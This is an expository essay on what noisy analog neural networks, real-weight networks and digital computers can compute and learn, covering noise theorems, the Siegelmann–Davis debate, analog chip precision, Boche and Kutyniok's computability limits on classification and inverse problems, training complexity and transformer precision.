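An analog chip stores a weight as a physical quantity, such as the conductance of a memory cell, and adds by combining currents. Conductance can vary continuously, so in theory it can represent a number with infinitely many digits, which a binary format cannot. But conductance also fluctuates, and two theorems from the 1990s established what a recurrent network can still compute when its units fluctuate.

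### Noise of a fixed size leaves a finite automaton

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, model a network's state as a point in a bounded region, with one coordinate for each unit. Each input symbol moves the point, and then noise shifts it at random. The network recognises a language with reliability $\rho$ if it accepts every string in the language with probability at least $1/2+\rho$ and every other string with probability at most $1/2-\rho$. They prove that every language recognised by such a network is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can decide it. This holds for any real weights, unlimited time and arbitrarily weak noise, as long as the noise spreads the point out smoothly.

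The proof shows that a noisy network can be in only finitely many distinguishable situations. After reading a string, the network has a probability distribution over the region instead of a definite position. Because noise smooths these distributions and the region is bounded, only finitely many of them can differ from one another by more than a given amount. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution, applying the same random steps to both distributions cannot increase the difference between them. So when the same symbols are added to both strings, the network accepts the two longer strings with nearly equal probability. If those probabilities always differ by less than $2\rho$, the network must give both longer strings the same answer, and one state of a finite automaton can represent both original strings.

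The result depends on this smoothing. An earlier proof by Casey, for the special case of perfectly reliable output, assumed that a bounded region holds only finitely many separate patches. Maass and Orponen point out that this is false, because the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are all separate and lie between 0 and 1. Noise of a fixed size rules out these ever-smaller patches. If a unit's value lies between 0 and 1 and noise smears it by 0.01 in each direction, the unit can hold only about 50 values whose noisy ranges don't overlap, which is 5.6 bits.

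This theorem rules out the stack as well as the uncomputable weight, so a noisy network with rational weights also falls below a Turing machine. That seems to conflict with *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that analog computation has exactly the power of a Turing machine if it has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances. The results probably differ because Maass and Orponen fix one noise level for inputs of every length. If an engineer may lower the noise as the computation grows, the device gains memory, and Ulmann and colleagues report a recent proof that a Turing machine's memory corresponds to the precision of the continuous quantities. Under either assumption about noise, the device is no more powerful than a Turing machine.

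### Gaussian noise erases the start of the input

Gaussian noise is usually small but can move a unit's value by any amount. Maass and Sontag show in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that under such noise no recurrent network, whatever its size and weights, can reliably recognise the strings that begin with 0, though some can recognise the strings that end with 0. Apart from finitely many short strings, a noisy network's answer can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent symbols.

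Each step has some probability $c$ of putting the network in a state that doesn't depend on its previous one, which erases everything it had read. After $r$ steps, the chance that the network retains any information about the beginning of the input is at most $(1-c)^r$. If the network has to be right 90% of the time, the correct answer can't depend on the beginning once this bound drops below 0.8. With $c=0.01$, that happens after 23 symbols.

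The limit on memory is much longer for a network with many units. Suppose each of 100 units independently has a one-half chance of forgetting at each step. All of them forget at once with probability $2^{-100}$, and the same calculation allows the network to remember its first symbol for about $3\times10^{29}$ steps. So the theorem doesn't show that noisy hardware forgets quickly in practice, and laptops store data reliably even though their transistors are noisy. It does show that noisy networks can't recognize any uncomputable language, because any finite limit on memory is enough to rule that out.

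### Siegelmann's reply, and networks that toss coins

*Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) argues that the networks are less delicate than they look, because $T$ steps provably need only about $T$ bits of precision. Siegelmann calls this tolerance of small changes a "weak property of robustness". It is weak because the tolerable error shrinks exponentially with the length of the computation, whereas the noise on a chip stays the same size. Siegelmann concedes that continuous noise may limit the networks to recognizing regular languages or an even smaller class.

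Ten years later, *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity* (Siegelmann, 2013) proposed a way around this, using a network that keeps adding units of fixed precision. Noise need not harm such a network. But the new units must already contain the right digits when they are added, and the paper does not explain where those digits come from.

Some kinds of randomness add computational power. Siegelmann gave networks with rational weights a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, where $p$ is a real number. The units receive only the results of the flips. In polynomial time, these networks decide the problems in BPP/log\*, the class that a randomised polynomial-time program can solve with advice of logarithmic length, which includes some uncomputable problems.

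The network gets its advice by estimating $p$ from the tosses. The typical error after $n$ tosses is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so each further binary digit of $p$ takes four times as many tosses. Ten digits take about a million tosses. Thirty digits take about $10^{18}$, or 36 years at a billion tosses per second, and $p$ must not drift by even one part in a billion during that time. A polynomial number of tosses therefore yields only logarithmically many digits. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the power of these networks depends on the information in $p$, just as the power of networks with real weights depends on the information in those weights. If a program can calculate $p$, the coin does not let the network recognize uncomputable languages.

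### What training can put into a weight

A training program starts from stored numbers, reads a finite dataset and makes a finite number of updates, so the weights it produces are finite strings. Any finite string is computable, because a program can contain it. The bits of the weights come from the code, the data and any random choices made during training. Timing differences between processors can change the order of additions and hence the final weights, but a finite run contains only finitely many such differences.

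Training with exact real arithmetic would still produce computable weights if the starting weights and data were computable. Each update consists of sums, products and functions such as the exponential, all of which turn computable numbers into computable numbers. ReLU complicates this slightly, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and no program can always tell whether a total is exactly zero. But a finite run meets only finitely many such cases, so a program can contain the list of correct answers and compute the final weights, even if no single method finds them for every training run. Such weights add nothing to a Turing machine's power. Davis (2002) made the same point in *Precision and Turing-computability*, part of a mailing-list exchange about Siegelmann's work.

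Training that never ended could be an exception to this argument. For example, a rule could set a weight at step $t$ to the sum of $2^{-n}$ over every $n \le t$ for which the $n$th Turing machine halts within $t$ steps. Each value is a fraction that a program can calculate, but the values rise towards a limit that no program can calculate. Actual training runs stop after finitely many steps, so they never reach that limit.

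### Random digits are uncomputable and still useless

Training usually starts from random weights. Most software generates them deterministically from a short number, the seed, which is another finite input. Some systems take random bits from a physical source such as thermal noise. No program predicts those bits, but a training run uses only finitely many of them.

Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so a weight with infinitely many random digits would almost certainly be uncomputable too, as Piccinini notes in *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*. But the weight would be useful only if its digits encoded the answer to some question. The chance that 100 random bits correctly encode which of the first 100 Turing machines halt is one in $2^{100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$.

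Reading random digits as it runs also doesn't let a program decide an uncomputable language, if it must answer every question about the language correctly with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary program can find the same answers without randomness by trying all possible strings of random digits, at greater and greater lengths, until the runs that give one answer account for more than half of the total probability.

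Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, study networks that keep learning. They prove that a network with rational weights reaches P/poly if some of its weights may switch between two values, such as 0 and 1, while it runs. They add that such a network is more powerful than a Turing machine only if the pattern of switching is uncomputable, and they suggest that nature could supply such patterns, for instance through quantum randomness. Quantum randomness would make the pattern uncomputable, but the argument above shows that a network with random switching still can't decide an uncomputable language; the theorem needs a pattern that encodes the right advice.

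Siegelmann argues more broadly that a learning machine exchanges information with its surroundings and becomes a different Turing machine after each exchange, so no single Turing machine can simulate it over its whole lifetime. This is true, but it is equally true of a laptop that keeps downloading files, and in both cases any extra power comes from the source of the information.

### Davis's objection and the replies

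Davis's main complaint was that the networks' extra power comes only from what someone has put into them: "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." The mathematician José Félix Costa replied that the inputs are ordinary finite strings, that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly, and that he was not claiming anyone could build such a machine. Davis answered that the weights are in effect inputs.

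The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Costa and Leong (2013), in *The ARNN model relativises P = NP and P ≠ NP*, defend the classification of these networks as worthwhile mathematics but accept that nobody can set the weights "in a programmable fashion" to compute beyond the Turing limit. The remaining dispute is whether nature might have set them already. Siegelmann gives the example of the planets, which move according to the exact values of their masses whether or not anyone can measure them. Piccinini replies that a quantity counts towards computation only if an observer can use it. This seems right for anyone assessing a machine, since an answer that nobody can read is no use to them.

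Siegelmann also answers that only the first part of a weight's digits needs to be uncomputable, since a finite computation reads only that part. This answer fails because every finite string of digits is computable. Only the whole infinite sequence can be uncomputable, and no finite computation reads all of it.

Even a perfect natural constant would be slow to read. Costa's *The Power of Analogue-digital Machines* summarises a series of papers on Turing machines that obtain digits by running physical experiments, such as comparing an unknown quantity with a known one. Under the laws governing these experiments, the time needed grows at least exponentially with the number of bits. If the first bit took a microsecond and each further bit doubled the total time, 20 bits would take about half a second and 50 bits about 18 years. In polynomial time such a machine gets only logarithmically many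 digits, as with the coin, and its power drops from P/poly to roughly BPP//log\*, a close relative of the coin network's class. The same drop occurs when a smooth sigmoid replaces the saturated-linear function in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks.

Noise also matters for proposals that treat analog hardware as an idealised BSS machine, such as *Neuromorphic Twins for Networked Control and Decision-Making* (Boche, Böck and colleagues, 2022). Maass and Orponen say that their noise model extends to the BSS machine with minor adjustments, and that their results then bound the noisy machine's power.

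### From a noise level to a number of bits

Engineers who build analog chips work with far fewer bits than are assumed in this dispute. *DARTH-PUM* (2026), which describes a design for computing inside memory, gives a maximum of roughly 6 to 12 bits per analog device. The limit often comes from the converter that checks each value as the chip writes it.

Stored weights also lose precision after they are written. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) estimates the effective precision of a vision transformer's weights in two kinds of memory cell, phase-change memory (PCM) and resistive memory (ReRAM). The estimates apparently come from a device simulator, not from measurements on a chip.

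| Effective bits per weight | After 1 second | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCM, average error | 4.62 | 4.44 | 4.27 | 4.17 |
| PCM, at the worst conductance | 3.32 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 1.86 |
| ReRAM, average error | 5.67 | 4.41 | 4.06 | 3.91 |

The formula behind the table is

$$b_{\text{eff}}=\log_2\frac{2w_{\max}}{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_w},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight the cell can represent and $\sigma_w$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error. Rounding to steps of width $\Delta$ produces a typical error of $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$, so noise of size $\sigma_w$ does as much damage as rounding to steps of $\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_w$. The formula counts how many such steps fit between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$.

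If the noise is 3% of the largest weight, the signal-to-noise ratio is 33 to 1, or 30.5 decibels, and the formula gives $\log_2(2/0.104)\approx4.27$ bits, the table's value for PCM after a day. Halving the noise raises the ratio by about 6 decibels and adds one bit. The 4.27 bits is an average, so it overstates what one cell can store reliably. For a level to be read correctly about 997 times in 1,000, the levels must be six standard deviations of the noise apart, which allows 12 levels, or 3.6 bits.

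Siegelmann and Sontag's example, a circuit of four gates, needs about 82 bits in a single weight. Averaging repeated reads of one cell gains a bit for every fourfold increase in reads, so going from 4.27 bits to 82 would take around $10^{47}$ reads, and averaging does not reduce errors from writing or drift. The practical solution is to spread a number over several cells, like digits. Aktukmak and Roberts (2026), in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix–Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*, calculate the best split from the device's noise. In simulation, their split is 3.3 decibels more accurate than the common one, a gain of about half a bit.

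Spread out like this, the 82 bits fit into 20 cells at 4.27 bits each, and the chip stores advice as any digital memory does. A vision transformer with 86 million weights would hold about 367 million bits at this precision. If an adviser supplied $n^2$ bits for each input length $n$, the advice for all lengths up to about 1,030 would fill the chip. An ordinary program can contain advice of bounded length, as Cabessa and Strozecki note, and here that advice would be a 46-megabyte file.

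## Testing the claim that digital computers cannot solve or learn a task

According to the theorems about real weights, some neural networks can compute more than Turing machines. Other theorems limit what digital computers can do on tasks that people give to neural networks, such as sorting images into classes, reconstructing medical scans and finding good weights from data. Holger Boche, Gitta Kutyniok and their co-workers in Munich proved many of these results, and Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved several others. Most of their theorems concern a Turing machine that can read its input to any accuracy. If even this machine fails at a task, a chip seems bound to fail too. Testing such a claim means finding out exactly what the machine cannot do and whether anyone needs it done.

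### No solver, or no way to learn one

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a Type 1 failure, no program can solve the task with a guarantee on every input. In a Type 2 failure, each task has a correct solver, which may even be a small neural network with computable weights, but every learning program fails to find the solver for some task, whatever training examples it receives.

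A Type 1 failure rules out every digital method, including deep learning, because a trained network is itself a program. A Type 2 failure concerns only the search for the network's weights.

Boche and colleagues changed the definition of Type 1 between versions. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that every algorithm gives an incorrect solution to some instance. In the 2025 version, they wrote only that a correct solution is not guaranteed. The later wording is more accurate because a program that compares $x$ with 0 by reading more and more digits never gives a wrong answer, but runs forever at $x=0$.

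### Classes that touch

A classifier gives each input one of finitely many labels. Computable functions over the reals are continuous, so they cannot jump from one label to another. A simple example is the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for zero and above. It is uncomputable for the same reason as the exact test of whether $x\ge0$. No program can approximate it everywhere with an error below 1, and a program that always outputs 0 already has an error of 1.

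Images behave the same way if each pixel's brightness can be any real number from 0 to 255, because one can then fade any image gradually into any other. Somewhere between a cat and a dog the correct label changes, and at that point no finite number of digits of the pixel values determines the label. Boche and colleagues conclude that on such a domain a program can compute only classifiers that give every image the same label.

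A gap between the classes removes the difficulty. If one class is the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other is the numbers between 2 and 3, a program can read $x$ to within 0.4 and compare the result with 1.5. The difficulty returns if the classifier must also recognise inputs that belong to neither class, as many applications require, because "neither" fills the gap.

Boche and colleagues also state more generally that a classifier is uncomputable whenever two of its classes have distance zero, which is too broad. A program can label every number between 0 and 2 except 1 as below or above 1, even though the two classes have distance zero. Every input differs from 1 by some amount, so a program that keeps reading digits always reaches the right answer. The obstacle is an input that lies exactly on the boundary.

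### A comparison that may answer either way

The standard fix is to accept either answer near the boundary. Given a tolerance $\delta$, the program must answer "yes" if $x\ge\delta$ and "no" if $x\le-\delta$, and may give either answer in between. It reads $x$ to within $\delta/2$ and answers "yes" if the reading is zero or more, and "no" otherwise. If $x\ge\delta$, the reading is at least $\delta/2$, and if $x\le-\delta$, the reading is at most $-\delta/2$, so the answer is right in both cases. The program always stops, and for $\delta=0.001$, eleven binary places are enough.

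This does not contradict the theorem, because the program no longer computes a function of $x$. Inside the band, its answer depends on which approximation of $x$ it receives. Two computers can disagree about the same input, which matters if, for example, three controllers in an aircraft vote on a decision. The effect on a single classifier is small. If its scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the band with $\delta=0.001$ contains one input in a thousand. However, someone who chooses the inputs deliberately can aim for the band.

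The boundary also matters little for measured quantities, because measurement error already rules out the exact comparison that a Turing machine cannot make. If a thermometer accurate to 0.1 degrees reads 37.98, the patient's true temperature is between 37.88 and 38.08, so the reading doesn't settle whether it is at least 38. A BSS machine given that reading could only determine that 37.98 is less than 38.

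### Flagging one's own errors

A program that sometimes fails could still be safe if it reported its failures. Boche and colleagues consider a second program, a flag, that decides from the input whether the first program's answer is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. The flag has two possible outputs, so it is itself a classifier and must be continuous. They show that on a connected domain, a perfect flag exists only if some program can get within $\epsilon$ of the truth everywhere. No program can do this for the sign function when $\epsilon$ is below 1, so no program for the sign function has a perfect flag.

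They conclude that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for help when computability limits its performance, and that digital systems cannot meet strict legal demands for correctness. They add that it is unclear how much this limits performance in practice.

The theorem rules out only a flag with no misses and no false alarms, so a flag can still catch every failure if it sometimes asks for help unnecessarily. Suppose a program approximates the sign function by $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(x)$. Its error is below 0.1 exactly when $|x|$ is greater than about 6.314. Let the flag measure $x$ to within 0.01 and ask for help whenever the measured value is between −6.33 and 6.33. This flag catches every error of 0.1 or more. It also sometimes asks unnecessarily when $|x|$ is between about 6.314 and 6.34.

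Building this flag required knowing where the sign function jumps. Nobody has a formula for the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", so nobody can build the corresponding flag for a car. This is a serious problem, but exact real arithmetic would not solve it, because it comes from ignorance about the task.

### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

An inverse problem asks for the cause of some measurements, such as the image behind the signals of an MRI scanner. The usual model is $y=Ax+e$. The list $x$ holds the $N$ unknown pixel values, $y$ holds the $m$ measurements, the matrix $A$ describes the scanner, and $e$ is noise. With fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the data, so a further rule has to pick one. Basis pursuit picks the image with the smallest total brightness among those that fit well enough:

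$$\min_x\ \sum_i|x_i|\quad\text{such that}\quad\|Ax-y\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The lasso is a closely related rule that minimises a weighted sum of the total brightness and the misfit. Both rules favour images with few non-zero entries. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022), Boche, Fono and Kutyniok ask whether one program could carry out either rule for every matrix of a given size.

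Their proof uses a case that one can solve by hand, with a single measurement $y=1$. With two pixels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the solution puts all the brightness into the pixel with the larger entry in $A$:

| $A$ | Best image | Total brightness |
|---|---|---|
| (1.001, 1) | (0.8991, 0) | 0.8991 |
| (1, 1.001) | (0, 0.8991) | 0.8991 |
| (1, 1) | Any split of 0.9 between the pixels | 0.9 |

Suppose a program receives approximations of $A=(1,1)$ and has to output an image after reading finitely many digits. The same digits also fit $(1+2^{-m},1)$ and $(1,1+2^{-m})$ for some large $m$, and the best images for these two matrices are about 1.27 apart. The program's image is therefore wrong by at least 0.63 for one of them. In the general theorem, no program gets within 1/4 of the basis pursuit solution, or within 1/8 of the lasso solution, for all matrices and measurements up to a certain size.

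Boche and colleagues add that an error of at least 1/10 remains even if every input is well-conditioned, which usually means that a small change in the input has a small effect on the solution. This is less alarming than it sounds, because when a problem has several solutions, their measure of conditioning compares only the closest pair of solutions before and after the change. At $A=(1,1)$ every split is a solution, so there is always a close one, and the measure does not register the jump from one pixel to the other.

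The theorem also requires a single program that works for every $A$, but a hospital scanner has only one matrix. In their paper on real-number hardware, Boche and colleagues accept that a digital solver built for a particular inverse problem may exist. If $A$ consists of exact fractions, a program can compare the two entries in the example. Boche and colleagues reply that a restriction to fractions is unrealistic because numbers such as π and √2 appear in most practical problems.

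### What exact real arithmetic changes

A BSS machine solves the two-pixel example with one comparison. For the general problem with real numbers, Boche and colleagues write each pixel value as a difference of two non-negative numbers. The total brightness and the condition on the misfit then involve only polynomials, and an algorithm that goes back to Alfred Tarski finds the minimum exactly. They prove this for basis pursuit and for the lasso with a squared misfit.

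The advantage is smaller for MRI because its measurements are complex numbers. The size of a complex number $a+bi$ is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and an exact BSS machine cannot compute square roots. The positive result holds again if $|a|+|b|$ replaces this size, but that is a slightly different problem.

A bigger limitation is that the BSS machine must receive $A$ and $y$ exactly. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) studies machines that receive approximations. Its barriers also apply to BSS machines given approximations and, according to the paper, even to a machine that can solve the halting problem. So the obstacle is missing information about the input, which more computing power does not supply.

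Boche and colleagues object that using approximate inputs ignores the main strength of a BSS machine, its exact arithmetic. This is a fair point about the model, but a scanner's measurements are correct to only a few digits, so the version with approximate inputs is the relevant one for someone reading a scan.

### Find the jump and ask what a wrong choice costs

*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) generalises the two-pixel argument to many optimisation problems, including the search for a neural network's weights. Roughly, if the best solution jumps by a distance $\kappa$ as the problem changes continuously, no program can always get closer than $\kappa/2$ to it. In several of the paper's examples, the best value of the objective is still computable.

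Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $(w^2-1)^2+tw$, where the small number $t$ depends on the training data. The loss has two valleys, near $w=-1$ and $w=1$. The left valley is deeper if $t$ is slightly positive, and the right one is deeper if $t$ is slightly negative. The best weight therefore jumps by 2 at $t=0$, and no program can find it for every $t$. But if $t=10^{-10}$, ending up in the wrong valley raises the loss by only $2\times10^{-10}$, so either valley is good enough for someone who just wants a low loss.

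This suggests checking any impossibility result of this kind by finding the input where the correct answer jumps and working out how much a wrong answer there matters. For the sign function, a wrong answer within the tolerance usually doesn't matter. In the inverse problem, it can. With $A=(1.001,1)$, a program could output the compromise (0.45, 0.45), which fits the measurement and has a total brightness of 0.9, only 0.1% above the minimum. This is an excellent solution to the optimisation problem, but the picture shows two dim pixels instead of one bright one, which may matter to a radiologist.

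No machine could do better from these data, because with this $A$ the images (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) produce the measurements 0.9009 and 0.9, while the noise can be as large as 0.1. Colbrook and colleagues call a method "kernel aware" if it never distinguishes between images that the scanner maps to almost the same measurements. They give a condition on $A$ under which an algorithm can build accurate and stable networks, and show that suitable randomised sampling patterns, of the kind used for MRI, satisfy it with high probability. Each further correct digit requires only a fixed number of extra layers in such a network.

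Checking for a discontinuity does not catch every uncomputable function. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions*, a paper from June 2026, quotes a remark from the literature that uncomputable functions are often uncomputable simply because they are discontinuous. But Boche and colleagues mention computable functions whose derivative is continuous and still cannot be computed by any program. Methods that improve a solution step by step raise a related difficulty. Boche and colleagues show that even when such a method provably converges to the best image, no general rule for stopping it can guarantee how close the result is to that image. Stopping rules based on the loss remain possible in many cases.

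### Good networks that no algorithm finds

The inverse problems also produce Type 2 failures. Colbrook and colleagues prove that accurate networks exist for them, and then pick any whole number $K$ above 2 and any number of samples $L$. For each choice there is a class of well-conditioned problems with three properties:

- No training algorithm, even a randomised one, produces a network with $K$ correct digits with probability above 1/2.
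- Some algorithm reaches $K-1$ digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training examples.
- Some algorithm reaches $K-2$ digits with at most $L$ examples.

The class depends on $K$, so one can place the barrier at any digit. With $K=3$, a network with three correct digits cannot be computed, but one with a single correct digit is easy to compute. With $K=10$, nine correct digits are achievable, and a network in binary32 could not represent the difference between nine and ten because that format holds about seven. The theorem shows that barriers exist at every level of accuracy, but not where the barrier lies for a given scanner, or whether there is one.

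The barrier appears in experiments. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* reports on two kinds of network trained on three such classes, each with its barrier at a different digit. The largest errors were about 0.3, 0.003 and 0.000003, so accuracy fell just short of the next digit in each case.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* describes a different obstacle. For many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. The remedy is to let the size of the network vary, not to compute with more digits.

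Boche and colleagues prove the most general training theorem. It applies to any architecture with at least one hidden layer and at least three units in its first layer, any common activation, any computable learning program and any fixed dataset size. In each case there is a network with computable weights for which no dataset of that size, drawn from a bounded region, leads the program to weights close to those of any network that computes the same function.

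A narrow spike shows why. Three ReLU units can produce a function that is zero except on a tiny interval, where it rises to a peak and falls again. A learning program that accepts every real input is continuous, so on a bounded region of data its weights stay below some limit, say 1,000. A spike with a slope of 4 million and a height of one millionth needs a weight of more than 1,154, because a three-unit network with weights of at most $W$ has a slope of at most $3W^2$. The labels all lie between zero and one millionth, so the data stay in the bounded region and the program never returns such a weight, however many examples it is given.

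The spike is about $5\times10^{-13}$ wide. Neighbouring binary32 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so a spike in that range usually falls between two of them, where no input to the deployed network can land. Even for the idealised network, a learner that returns the zero function is off by at most one millionth. The theorem measures the distance between weights, but networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

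### Learning with a tolerance, and learning with integers

Boche and colleagues also prove positive results. If the learned network only has to match the training labels to within $\epsilon$, one program succeeds for every network of the given architecture. It goes through all networks with rational weights in turn and tests each on the data with a tolerant comparison. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the program can estimate each error to within 0.0025 and accept the network if all the estimates are below 0.005. The true errors are then below 0.0075, and any network with errors below 0.0025 is sure to pass. Some network with rational weights has errors that small, so the search ends.

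A network that matches the training data may still be wrong on other inputs. But a known limit on the weights also limits the network's slope, which extends the guarantee to a small neighbourhood of each example. With one input between 0 and 1, three hidden units and weights of at most 1, both the true and the learned network have a slope of at most 3, and about 1,200 evenly spaced examples guarantee an error below 0.01 everywhere. An equally fine grid in ten dimensions has around $6\times10^{30}$ points. Boche and colleagues say that their algorithm serves theoretical analysis and does not generally translate into a practical one.

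When the weights and data are integers, which covers fixed-point formats, a program can find a network that matches every training label exactly, with no tolerance. Classification also becomes computable if the inputs come from a bounded set, because a bounded set of integer inputs is finite and a program can contain a table of the answers.

This settles the Type 1 question for deployed classifiers only in a weak sense. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels give $2^{6272}$ possible inputs, far too many to list in a table. The theorem also guarantees only that a correct program exists. Someone still has to know the right label for each image, which is the difficult part of the task.

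### Does the rounded task match the original one?

Quantising a task changes the problem, and Boche and colleagues warn that no program can certify, for each input, whether the original and quantised problems have nearly the same answer. They compare an uncomputable function $f(x)$ with $f$ evaluated at the whole number nearest to $x$. For example, let $f$ be 1 for zero and above and 0 for negative numbers. Then $f(-0.3)$ is 0, but −0.3 rounds to 0, and $f(0)$ is 1. The two answers differ exactly when $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0. A perfect certifier would have to detect both ends of this interval, which a program working from approximations of $x$ cannot do.

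They state this for every uncomputable function, which is again slightly too broad. If $f$ jumps at 1/2 instead of 0, and $f(1/2) = 0$, then rounding by their rule never changes the answer, and the certifier can approve every input. The problem arises only if the jump falls inside a rounding interval.

A tolerant certifier, like the cautious flag, is possible in the first example. It approves only inputs that are clearly outside the interval from −0.5 to 0, so it also refuses some inputs where rounding did no harm. Someone who has to defend a deployed classifier would benefit from knowing how many of the inputs it receives in practice would be refused, and can estimate this from data.

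### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability can be undecidable*, found a limit on learning that is unrelated to Turing machines. In their example, a website's operator wants to choose a group of visitors to target. Each visitor corresponds to a real number between 0 and 1, and the traffic comes from finitely many visitors, with unknown probabilities. A learner is given a random sample of visits and must name a finite set of visitors. It succeeds if, with probability at least two-thirds, this set accounts for at least two-thirds of future traffic.

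If the possible visitors formed a list (first, second, third and so on), the learner could simply name everyone up to the sampled visitor furthest down the list. After $n$ visits, the chance that the next visitor is further down the list than all the previous ones is at most $1/(n+1)$. Eight visits are enough, because the expected share of missed traffic is then at most 1/9, so the share exceeds 1/3 at most a third of the time.

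The real numbers cannot be put in a list, and whether a learner exists depends on how much larger than a list they are. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the reals. If it is true, the reals can be ordered so that the predecessors of each one can be listed, and a refined version of the method works. If there are infinitely many sizes in between, no learner exists. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, and those axioms do not settle whether a learner exists either.

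In this theorem, a learner is any rule that assigns sets to samples, whether or not a program can compute it. The result no longer holds once the visitors have identifiers that a computer can store. There are 1,065,353,217 binary32 numbers from 0 to 1, so the learner can name all of them and capture all the traffic without seeing any visits. If identifiers can be text of any length, they can still be put in a list, and the easy method applies.

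### The cost of perfect training

Even where a best set of weights exists and a program can find it, the search may take too long. The yes-or-no version of training is to decide whether some choice of weights brings the error on a given dataset down to a given level. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a classic theorem of Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that this problem is NP-complete even for a very small network. Their network has three units with yes-or-no outputs, two of them hidden, and the problem is to decide whether some weights classify every example correctly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a typical training run may still be easy.

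If each weight has a fixed number of bits, training is in NP for any network that a program can evaluate quickly, because the weights serve as the solution to check. A thousand 8-bit weights take up a kilobyte, and checking them means running the network once on each training example. Finding them can be much harder, since there are $2^{8000}$ possible settings.

This argument can fail for real weights, because the best ones may have no short description. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, proved that training with real weights is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A BSS machine can solve that problem by guessing a solution and checking it. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues later showed that deciding whether a perfect fit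 exists is this hard even for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. Some of their datasets contain only rational numbers but can be fitted perfectly only with irrational weights.

Most researchers expect the existential theory of the reals to be harder than NP, but nobody has proved it. Meiburg proved in 2026 that this problem is in the counting hierarchy, so exact training is there too. The extra difficulty arises when the outputs must match real numbers exactly. If a network of fixed depth only has to give the right yes or no on strings of 0s and 1s, short rational weights are enough by Maass's 1997 theorem, and training stays in NP.

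Whether a network can fit its training data perfectly can depend on the number format. For example, a single recurrent unit that multiplies its value by the same weight $w$ at each of two steps turns the input 1 into $w^2$. The only training example has the target output 2. In the idealised network, $w=\sqrt2$ gives a perfect fit. In binary32 no weight does, because the two numbers closest to $\sqrt2$ are about 1.41421354 and 1.41421366, and their rounded squares are 1.99999988 and 2.00000024. In bfloat16, $w=1.4140625$ gives a perfect fit, because its square is about 1.99957 and the nearest number in the format is 2.

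## Checking how much precision a transformer needs for a task

The practical question for the transformers behind language models is whether they have enough bits of precision for a task, and still have enough when the input gets longer. Some researchers have proved that transformers can run any program, and others that a transformer cannot do ordinary arithmetic. These results look contradictory because they rest on different assumptions about what can grow with the input.

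### What attention does with its numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. An attention layer computes three shorter lists from each of these: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and position $i$ receives the weighted average $z_i$ of the values:

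$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j.$$

A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, side by side. A small ReLU network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final position to score every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from these scores. A model that uses chain of thought writes intermediate text in this way and reads it back before it answers. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. Many proofs replace softmax with hardmax, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or shares it equally if several tie.

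Suppose a layer gives equal weight to 1,000 tokens to find what share of them are 1s. With 500 ones the average is 0.5, with 501 it is 0.501, and bfloat16 rounds both to 0.5. If the network uses the values 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the averages are 0 and 0.002, which bfloat16 can tell apart, though the chip may still lose small terms while adding. The number of bits a task needs therefore depends on how the network does it. A better encoding, more units, more layers or more written steps can make up for lower precision.

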